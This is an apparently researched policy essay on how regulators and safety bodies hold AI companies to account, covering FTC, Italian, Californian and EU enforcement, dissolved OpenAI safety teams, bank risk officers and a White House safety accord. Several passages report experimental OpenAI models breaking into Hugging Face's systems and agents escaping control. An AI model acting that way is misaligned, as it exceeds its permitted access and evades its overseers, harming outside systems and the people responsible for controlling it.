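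The cities and companies were good targets because they were large and famous and their pollution was visible. The agency could also rely on existing water pollution law, so it did not need a court to accept a new theory. But the targets had much to lose, so the cases showed more than an easy win against a small fraud would have.

The White House did not always support him. After a court ordered Armco Steel to stop discharging waste into the Houston Ship Channel in 1971, the company's president appealed to President Nixon, and the government agreed to softer terms.

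The effect of these cases is hard to separate from that of public opinion. Millions of Americans had joined the first Earth Day in April 1970, and that December Nixon signed the Clean Air Act, which set deadlines and let citizens sue to enforce it. The EPA might have become powerful even if it had started slowly. Marc Landy, Marc Roberts and Stephen Thomas, in *The Environmental Protection Agency* (1990), also question whether the early emphasis on confrontation was wise, since it distracted the agency from working out which risks mattered most.

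The EPA's reputation for strict enforcement did not prevent Anne Gorsuch, who became head of the agency in 1981, from sharply cutting enforcement, but it may have helped the agency recover. Congress investigated, Gorsuch resigned in 1983, and President Reagan brought back Ruckelshaus, who was still known for strict enforcement.

### From safety rules to recalls

The US auto-safety regulator, now called the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, began in 1966 with the power to make rules for all new cars. Its most ambitious rule required "passive restraints", such as air bags, which protect people who don't fasten their seat belts. Carmakers sued, and in December 1972 a federal appeals court, in *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation*, accepted that the agency could require technology that was not yet ready for sale. But the court blocked the rule because the agency had not described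 its crash-test dummy precisely enough for different companies to get the same test results.

The agency had won on the large question but lost on a technical detail. In *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), the legal scholars Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst argue that this kind of court review changed what the agency did. Regulators had to justify a new rule with extensive evidence, which judges examined closely. To order a recall, regulators only had to show that a car had a defect, and judges readily accepted their findings. From the mid-1970s the agency made few important new rules but recalled millions of cars.

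Recalls are less useful than safety rules because defects cause only a small share of crashes, while a rule can protect people in almost any crash. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimates that frontal air bags had saved more than 50,000 lives in the United States by 2017. Cars were not required to have any form of passive restraint until a phase-in began with 1987 models.

This is the best evidence among the historical cases that an early defeat can have lasting effects. In the argument about safety committees, owners respond to a defeat by submitting fewer cases. This case adds another mechanism, in which the regulators themselves stopped attempting the kind of action they had lost on.

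Losses in court may not fully explain the agency's preference for recalls. While the dispute continued, the agency let carmakers fit a device that stopped a car from starting until the front-seat occupants fastened their belts. Drivers hated it, and in 1974 Congress barred the agency from requiring it, gave itself a way to veto passive-restraint rules and made manufacturers repair defects for free. After that, even an agency that had never lost in court would have had good reason to prefer recalls. Courts also sometimes protected safety rules. In 1983 the Supreme Court stopped the Reagan administration from dropping the passive-restraint requirement without adequate explanation.

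### The FTC's early AI cases

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has no special statute for AI cases. It relies on section 5 of the FTC Act, a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices.

In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the system had produced thousands of false matches, that staff had followed or publicly accused innocent customers, and that the company had failed to test its accuracy. The settlement required Rite Aid to delete the images and barred it from using face recognition for security for five years. The legal theory was important for AI because the FTC treated careless use of an inaccurate system as an unfair practice in itself.

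The order stood, but it required Rite Aid to give up little. The company had stopped using the system in 2020, was already bankrupt when it settled, and closed its last shops in 2025. Other retailers could use the order as a guide to what the FTC expected, though there is no good count of how many changed their practices.

In September 2024 the FTC announced five AI cases together as Operation AI Comply. Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr* notes that three of them concerned deceptive business opportunities, a familiar kind of fraud. The FTC used a bolder theory against Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant. The tool could produce convincing customer reviews from very little information, and some subscribers had generated tens of thousands. According to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*, the FTC argued that the tool's "likely only use" was to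 help people post fake reviews.

Rytr had not posted any reviews itself. JD Supra's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* explains that the FTC relied partly on the "means and instrumentalities" theory, under which a company can be liable for giving others the means to deceive. Without admitting liability, Rytr agreed not to offer any service that generates reviews or testimonials. Two Republican commissioners dissented. One, Andrew Ferguson, objected to condemning an AI tool because some customers might misuse it.

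Ferguson later became chairman. On 22 December 2025 he and Mark Meador, then the only members of the five-seat commission, set the order aside, as Wiggin and Dana's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order* (2025) recounts. They did so because they found that the alleged facts did not violate section 5 and that the order burdened innovation without helping consumers. The decision left Rytr free to offer the service again. It was the FTC's first action under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*.

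The FTC's new commissioners disagreed with their predecessors, and a change of leadership explains that more easily than precedent does. No court had rejected the theory, so the FTC did not lose the way the auto-safety agency did. A court judgment would have been harder to erase than a settlement, but the FTC might not have won one.

The FTC's actions in 2026 suggest that the withdrawal did not generally weaken it. That summer it began to investigate OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. It confirmed this on 30 September, a day after technology leaders signed a voluntary accord at the White House (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI document demands of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the FTC wanted records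 on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies.

The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC would compare what the companies told customers about safety with what they did, which is a fairly safe legal theory. The FTC would not need the theory it abandoned in the Rytr case, because the companies' own models had broken into outside systems. Ferguson could therefore pursue these companies without contradicting his dissent.

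On 26 October, the day Anthropic was presenting its planned share offering to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from the company's executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. People at other AI companies had also received such demands, but Anthropic was the only company the FTC named. Anthropic had already warned investors that it expected disproportionate scrutiny from the government. If judges came to agree that the scrutiny was disproportionate, the FTC's reputation for fair procedure would suffer, even if its evidence was good.

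The FTC has not announced any finding against either company. Anthropic's warning shows that the investigation matters to its business, but not that the company has changed a model in response.

### Italy's ban and Italy's fine

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used an emergency power to order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. Ten days earlier, a fault had let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. The Garante also questioned OpenAI's legal basis for training on personal data and its lack of age checks. It had used the same power about eight weeks before against Replika, a companion chatbot.

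OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it four weeks later with several changes. It explained more clearly how it used personal data, asked new Italian users to confirm their age, and gave Europeans a form to object to the use of their data in training. The Garante obtained these changes without a trial, probably because losing a whole country's users was embarrassing for OpenAI and the changes were easy to make.

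In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI, the first on a generative AI company under the EU's privacy law, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). It also ordered OpenAI to run a public information campaign. A court in Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it, including the campaign order, on 18 March 2026, as OpenAI's lawyers announced in Wilson Sonsini's *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026).

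The court found that Italy had no jurisdiction, not that OpenAI had obeyed the law, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. OpenAI had no office in the EU when it launched ChatGPT, so any member state's regulator could act against it. It set up its European headquarters in Ireland during the Italian investigation. Under EU privacy law, the regulator in the country where a company has its main European base normally leads cross-border cases.

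PPC Land considers it a structural weakness that a company expecting a fine can move to a country with a friendlier regulator. OpenAI also had ordinary reasons to choose Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters. Either way, the Garante took 19 months to get from its emergency order to its final decision, which gave OpenAI time to change which regulator had jurisdiction over it.

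The Garante's fine against OpenAI was annulled, and Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) is right that this is a serious setback for privacy enforcement against AI. But the Garante's emergency ban had already changed the product, because OpenAI chose to comply before any court had examined the regulator's authority.

### California's new law and its old ones

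California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large AI developers to publish and follow a framework for preventing catastrophes, which it defines as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The law also bans misleading statements about compliance and requires companies to report certain serious incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

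Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators then weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry. The law still gives legal force to the if-then commitments that AI companies used to make voluntarily. A company can rewrite its framework, but the state can punish it for breaking whichever version is in force.

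The first public accusation came within six weeks and concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026 with a "High" rating for hacking ability under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that the framework required extra safeguards against misbehaviour by such a model, which OpenAI did not appear to have put in place. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) sets out both sides.

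OpenAI replied that a model needs those safeguards only if it combines high hacking ability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work alone for long periods. It said that indirect tests and its experts' judgement had not shown such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. But it admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy, and that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, disagreed that the wording was ambiguous.

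The dispute over this wording affects more than one model, because if a company can escape liability when its own framework is unclear, every company has a reason to write an unclear one. But a prosecution over a disputed reading would be a risky first case under a new law, and companies might learn from a defeat exactly how vague they can be. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, and no enforcement action on the complaint has become public. The only visible change came before the complaint, when OpenAI tried to clarify the wording in the safety report it published with the model.

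The break-in at Hugging Face in July exposed another limit of SB 53. State officials said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, said Newsom should have signed the earlier one. In August, OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

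Attorney General Rob Bonta used laws other than SB 53 against OpenAI. He announced a formal investigation in August, subpoenaed the company at the end of September and sued it on 16 November. The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. It names both the company and the nonprofit, which had made safety agreements with Bonta a year earlier.

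Bonta's complaint argues both that OpenAI misled the public and that it created a public nuisance. The deception claim alleges that OpenAI promised strict control of its experiments while missing or ignoring signs that agents had escaped, and courts have long experience with claims of this kind. It is much less certain that developing an AI model without enough safeguards can be a public nuisance, a term that traditionally covers things like polluted air and blocked roads. If a judge accepts that argument, California will have a way to control AI development before a product is released, which SB 53 mostly leaves to the companies. Bonta may still win on the deception claim if the judge rejects the nuisance argument.

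*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified. The company had strengthened its safeguards and published outside reports on the incident before the suit, so the suit cannot have caused those changes, though the investigation may have encouraged some of them.

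*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) predicts that California's early decisions about SB 53 will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. Those decisions include which companies the law covers, how detailed their frameworks must be and how officials sort incident reports. The prediction is plausible because New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks and may copy California's decisions. So far, however, the state's most forceful action against an AI company has relied on much older laws.

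### The EU AI Office's first months

The EU's AI Act has imposed obligations on developers of general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. On that date, its AI Office gained the power to demand documents, test models and order companies to reduce risks. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

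The European Commission had said it would start gently, with "technical compliance dialogues" as its "first tool of choice". In these dialogues, Commission staff discuss a company's practices with the company. But the Commission's enforcement powers took effect just after the Hugging Face incident. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

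The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. A company that gives misleading answers can be fined. More than 30 providers received requests, some about safety and security and others about copyright, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Developers of the models with the greatest potential risks received extra questions, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, who represents AI providers, had found the Office very cooperative until it sent the requests.

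On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time" for AI companies "to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their summer incidents. The Office had decided that the documents the companies provided voluntarily were insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

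Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to those incidents. It generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were experimental versions. A quick fine could therefore have ended like Italy's, with a court ruling that the regulator had no authority over the matter. Asking questions first lets the Office gather facts and look for a stronger legal argument, perhaps one based on a related model that Europeans can already use.

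This is a sensible way to begin, but it reveals little about whether the Office would take a popular model off the market. By early December, no fine, corrective order or recall had become public. Most of the relevant companies had signed a code of practice that explains how to comply with the Act, but they signed before the Office could punish anyone. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* predicted that the first months of enforcement would shape whether companies treat the code as a serious obligation or a voluntary gesture. The Office's questions give companies a reason to take the code seriously, but they have yet to see what happens after an unsatisfactory answer.

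### Silence without power and silence by choice

A regulator may take no action because it lacks the power to act or because it has decided not to. If it has the power and doesn't use it, companies may reasonably expect the same next time. They can't infer this when the regulator lacks the power, because its inaction doesn't show what it would do with more.

| Regulator and matter | Could it act? | Most likely reason for inaction |
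|---|---|---|
| European Commission, general-purpose models, August 2025 to August 2026 | It could talk to companies but not investigate or fine them | Lack of power |
| EU AI Office, no fines since August 2026 | Yes, though its authority over unreleased models is disputed | Mainly choice, and the need to gather facts |
| California, reporting of the Hugging Face incident | Not under SB 53, by the state's reading | Lack of power under that law |
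| California, complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex | Yes, if OpenAI broke its framework | Unknown |
| FTC, Rytr's review tool since December 2025 | The majorities of 2024 and 2025 disagreed | Choice, with a legal reason attached |
| Italy, the fine on OpenAI since March 2026 | No, according to the court in Rome | Lack of power |

A regulator may hold back because it lacks legal power or because it is unwilling to act. Its behavior after it gains new powers, or finds another law to use, helps show which. The AI Office sent formal requests 22 days after its powers began, so its earlier restraint was at least partly due to a lack of legal power. Bonta turned to nuisance and unfair competition law when SB 53 did not cover the break-in, which is good evidence that he was willing to act.

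The Rytr case is harder to classify because the commissioners gave both a legal reason and a policy reason. An agency that wants to leave an industry alone can read its statute narrowly and say it has no choice. Companies may then expect leniency only until different commissioners read the same statute more broadly.

California has said nothing publicly about GPT-5.3-Codex for almost ten months. Bonta may be investigating in private, may have concluded that OpenAI's reading was reasonable, or may prefer not to test a new law on an ambiguous sentence. Confidentiality protects a company from suspicion while officials check a complaint, and, as with the 40 companies, an untested threat of enforcement can keep others cautious. But if he has closed the matter, a short public explanation would tell other developers whether they can rely on ambiguous wording in their own frameworks.

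## What makes authority hard to take away

Regulators get their powers from law, so an AI company that objects to those powers has to persuade a court or a legislature to take them away. Most safety bodies inside companies have no such protection, because whoever gave them their authority can usually take it back.

An anchor makes authority harder to take away only if neither the owner nor the executives above the owner control it. A generous budget helps a safety body do its job, but it is not an anchor if the chief executive can cut it next year.

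Anchors also have to cover every easy way of weakening a body. Suppose abolishing a committee would cost a company $500 million in lawsuits and bad press, replacing its chair would cost $100 million, and moving its two analysts to another team would cost $2 million. A chief executive who wants to weaken the committee will move the analysts. The committee will keep all its formal powers but know much less.

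### Six possible anchors

*A legal basis* can be a statute, a company charter, a contract or an internal policy. A company can rewrite its policy quickly, but it needs the other party's consent to change a contract, usually a shareholder vote to change its charter, and new legislation to change a statute. Legislators do sometimes amend statutes. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed American banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee of directors, and Congress raised the threshold to $50 billion in 2018 (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019, *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*). A statute may also protect a body's existence more than its work. The 1957 reactor law preserved the government's advisory committee in 2025 but did not stop the president from ordering cuts to its staff.

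*Protection from dismissal* lets members rule against a chief executive without risking their seats. Members of Meta's Oversight Board serve three-year terms, and the board's trustees can remove them for breaking a code of conduct but not for how they decide cases. Such rules protect members only if courts uphold them. A 1914 law lets the president remove a member of the FTC only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed both Democratic members without alleging any of these, and the Supreme Court let one dismissal take effect while it considered the case.

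*A separate budget and staff* let a body find things out for itself. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the Oversight Board in 2019 and added $150 million in 2022, so Meta cannot take the money back after an unwelcome ruling. But the money will eventually run out, and Meta will decide whether to provide more. AI safety researchers also need computing power, which is harder to set aside because product teams compete for it.

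*Guaranteed information* works best when the body receives the facts without having to ask. The chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee must receive any safety information that the company's directors receive, but this doesn't help if nobody tells the directors. OpenAI ignored employees' security concerns months before the Hugging Face break-in, while executives pressed for faster testing, according to New York Times reporting relayed by Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. If those concerns never reached the directors, the chair had no right to hear them. A rule letting employees report directly to the committee would help. So would a right to demand an outside review, which Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has.

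*Publication* makes it harder to weaken a body quietly. To protect financial auditors, American securities rules require a listed company that dismisses its auditor to announce this within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements over the accounts. The company must also ask the auditor for a letter stating whether the announcement is accurate. It can still dismiss a difficult auditor, but investors will hear about it. Publication protects a body much less if the company chooses what to leave out, as Anthropic did when it removed much of METR's most informative evidence.

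*An outside party able to enforce* the rules supports all the other anchors, because a contract or a fixed term means little if nobody can act when the company ignores it. Two attorneys general have this role under their agreements with OpenAI. An enforcer may still not hear of a breach or may not want to act on it, and both attorneys general are elected, so their successors may have other priorities. Private lawsuits, such as the class action OpenAI faces over the Hugging Face break-in, are a poor substitute because people who sue over the harm generally have no right to make the company obey its own safety committee.

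### Safety teams that OpenAI dissolved

In July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Leike, and gave it four years to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team did research and had no authority to judge launches, so it was not quite a safety body, but its history is a good test of whether a promised budget holds up when nothing binds the company to provide it.

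Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never received anything close to 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for more computing power. The promise was also vague. Fortune's sources said OpenAI had not made clear whether the team would get the 20% every year or spread over four years. The 20% was a share of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, so the team's share of the total would fall as the company grew. If OpenAI's supply tripled every year, the promised amount would be 6.7% of the total after one year and 0.7% after three.

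Sutskever and Leike announced in May 2024 that they were leaving, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work more deeply across its research. John Schulman, another co-founder, took over the alignment work but left for Anthropic in August.

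That October, OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI. The team's departing head, Brundage, wrote that some of its projects would go to a new team called Mission Alignment. OpenAI closed that team too in February 2026 and moved its six or seven members elsewhere. The company called this routine reorganisation and gave the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, the title of chief futurist.

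Other companies have done the same. Microsoft cut its ethics and society team from about 30 people to seven in 2022 and eliminated it in March 2023, though it kept a separate Office of Responsible AI. Meta split up its Responsible AI team later that year and moved most of its members to the company's generative AI group.

None of these teams is known to have lost a dispute over a particular launch shortly before the team closed. Superalignment lost a series of disputes over computing power, and each refused request may have made the next refusal easier. But its sponsor, Sutskever, also lost much of his influence after the failed attempt to remove Altman, and the product teams wanted the same chips throughout. Those two facts explain Superalignment's decline at least as well as precedent does.

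### How to check that the work continued

OpenAI's explanation that the work continued in other teams could be true. A safety specialist who sits with the engineers hears about problems early, when they are easy to fix, and a separate team can become isolated. But the specialist works for a manager with a launch date to meet, and may have nobody else to appeal to.

Counting safety employees cannot settle the question. Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people at OpenAI had worked on the safety of future, highly capable systems and that only about 16 remained. Kolter put the number of safety staff in 2026 at about 200. Both figures may be right, because "safety" can include filtering abusive messages as well as research on controlling systems that don't exist yet.

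A better check would start with a list of the team's tasks when it closed. A year later, an outsider could ask who was doing each task, how much computing power they had, and whether they had published or delivered anything. If the team had a right to review launches or brief the directors, a specific person should now have that right. If the company can name people who do the research but nobody who can object to a launch, it has continued the team's work without preserving its authority. No such list is public for any of the three OpenAI teams.

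### Risk managers in the financial crisis

Banks provide the best numbers on whether a strong internal checker makes a difference, because many of them have similar risk departments and they all went through the crisis of 2007 and 2008. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed American bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets. They scored each bank for every year from 1994 to 2009 on six facts, mostly from its public filings:

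- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether that officer was one of the bank's executive officers
- whether the officer was among its five highest-paid executives
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the risk committee had experience in finance
- whether the committee met more often than the average for all the banks.

Many banks had a chief risk officer but gave the officer little power. In 81% of the yearly records, the bank had a chief risk officer or someone in an equivalent job, but that person was among the five highest-paid executives in only 21%. In 69% of the records, no independent director on the risk committee had worked in finance.

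Ellul and Yerramilli measured danger by *tail risk*, a bank's average share-price loss on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Over the whole period, a score one standard deviation higher (roughly the gap between a middling bank and one in the top sixth) was followed by 5.4% to 13.2% lower tail risk the next year, depending on the method. For a bank with the average tail risk of 4.7%, that would mean an average loss of 4.1% to 4.4% on the worst days. During the crisis, banks that had scored one standard deviation higher beforehand had about 10.6% less tail risk, as well as fewer bad loans and higher profits. Ellul and Yerramilli urge caution about the size of the crisis effects, which come from a simple comparison between banks.

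Cautious banks may take fewer risks and also hire stronger risk managers, in which case the managers might deserve little credit for the lower risk. The 13.2% figure partly accounts for this because it is based on comparing each bank with itself at other times, which removes fixed differences in culture. But a bank could still have become more cautious and strengthened its risk department at the same time. Ellul and Yerramilli tried two further statistical methods and concluded that such changes could not explain the whole pattern, though they think a bank's caution and its risk managers both matter in practice.

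They also found that banks rarely learned from an early shock. Russia's 1998 financial crisis hurt some banks much more than others. Those with above-average tail risk that year had weaker risk departments over the following decade, and did not strengthen them any faster than other banks. This favours the common-cause view, since a bank's way of doing business seems to have produced both the early losses and the later weakness. But the study did not record whether any risk manager had objected before the losses, so it cannot show what happens after a bank overrides its risk manager.

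### Requiring the office was not enough

The Dodd-Frank Act allowed a cleaner test because it forced some banks to create offices they had not chosen. Besides the risk committees, it required banks with at least $50 billion in assets to have a chief risk officer, with deadlines for both in 2015. Balasubramanyan and colleagues used data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015 to compare banks that had to make changes with banks that already complied, and banks just above each threshold with banks just below it.

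Neither the committee nor the officer had a clear effect on risk, and one method gave weak evidence that appointing an officer increased it. Risk fell across the industry after the law passed, but the new offices do not seem to have been the reason. The results are most reliable for banks near the thresholds, and the many other new rules could obscure a small benefit.

The two studies are compatible because Ellul and Yerramilli measured the risk managers' rank, pay and expertise, while the later study measured whether the offices existed. Together they suggest that a bank can satisfy a law by appointing someone nobody has to listen to, as Meyer and Rowan would have predicted.

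Rank and pay do not fully explain influence either. In *How Do Risk Managers Become Influential?*, Hall, Mikes and Millo (2015) followed risk managers at two British banks for five years, before, during and after the financial crisis. The managers had similar ability and potential, but those at one bank became involved in important decisions throughout the organisation, while those at the other had little influence outside their specialism. Hall and colleagues studied how the managers kept up personal contact with decision-makers and how they adopted and reworked reports and models to make them useful to others, which the paper calls *toolmaking*. Two banks are too few to show how often these practices work, but the study helps explain how people with the same formal position can end up with very different amounts of power.

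An AI safety team could do something similar. If product managers rely on its tests to decide whether a model is ready for customers, closing the team would hurt them too. That would make the team harder to remove, though it is not an anchor, because the company still controls the team. Personal contacts give weaker protection, because they are lost when the person who has them leaves. The team also risks becoming so useful to product managers that it stops objecting to anything they want.

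Outsiders could score AI companies much as banks are scored. They could compare the head of safety's rank and pay with the head of product's, and check the directors' expertise and how often they meet. Listed companies must publish some of these facts, so Anthropic would be easier to score after its planned stock market listing.

The size of the effects probably doesn't carry over to AI companies. A bank's bad loans hurt its own shareholders, and the share price reflects the damage quickly. The worst AI accidents would mostly hurt people outside the company, and some may be unprecedented, so researchers would have no losses to compare. There are also far fewer than 72 leading AI developers.

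### The White House accord

Six American companies have promised to create the kinds of offices that banks created, without a law that requires them. On 29 September 2026 Trump and representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's term for AI. It calls for four layers of checks, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes them:

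- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent it from entering computer systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes problems.

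The accord set no dates. The companies agreed on some in early December at a meeting with the government's AI task force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee. The December list names SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February. The auditors' work has no deadline, so a company could hire an auditor on time and wait years for a report.

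Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it, and safety advocates replied that a moral obligation is not enforceable, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended the accord as "a start", and its text allows that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

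Congress already had a draft that would do some of this. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page proposal that would require developers of the most advanced models to get audits from designated outside organisations, according to the government relations firm ML Strategies. It would also block certain state laws on AI development for three years. Trump still opposed federal legislation when he signed the accord, and Congress was at an impasse.

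The accord therefore does little to make the auditors' authority hard to take away. The companies choose their auditors, and nothing in the four layers stops them from dismissing an auditor or requires them to publish what the auditor finds. The best protection for now is political. A company might not want to embarrass President Trump, who has publicly praised its promise, but this protection depends on his continued interest.

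A public promise can also create some legal risk. If a company told customers that an independent auditor had approved its controls when none had, the FTC could call the claim deceptive under the law it already enforces. Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, is a vice chair of the task force. But Trump left out the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

None of the bodies created under the accord has yet faced a contested decision. OpenAI and Anthropic already employed people to check their models, so forming an internal team should require little of them. A real test would come if an auditor found serious faults a week before a major launch. The board committee would have to make sure the company fixed them, but the accord gives neither the committee nor the auditor the power to hold the model back in the meantime.

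### Two OpenAI bodies compared

The same six anchors show how much has changed at OpenAI since it and Microsoft ran their joint Deployment Safety Board.

| Anchor | Joint Deployment Safety Board, 2022 | Safety and Security Committee, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | An arrangement between two companies, on unpublished terms | A contract, backed by agreements with two attorneys general |
| Protection from dismissal | None known | None known, though the chair cannot be a director of the company |
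| Own budget and staff | None known | The nonprofit can insist on resources, but there is no public evidence of dedicated staff |
| Guaranteed information | A file on each model submitted for review | Regular reports, and for the chair, whatever safety information the company's directors receive |
| Publication | No duty known | A yearly public report on the company's mission, but no known duty to publish decisions |
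| Outside party able to enforce | No public authority; each company could complain to the other | The attorneys general, through the courts |

The committee would be much harder to abolish than the joint board was, but it may not be much harder to bypass, because it still depends on OpenAI's employees to tell it what is happening. An attorney general can go to court if the company takes away the committee's veto, but may never find out that somebody failed to report a crashed server.
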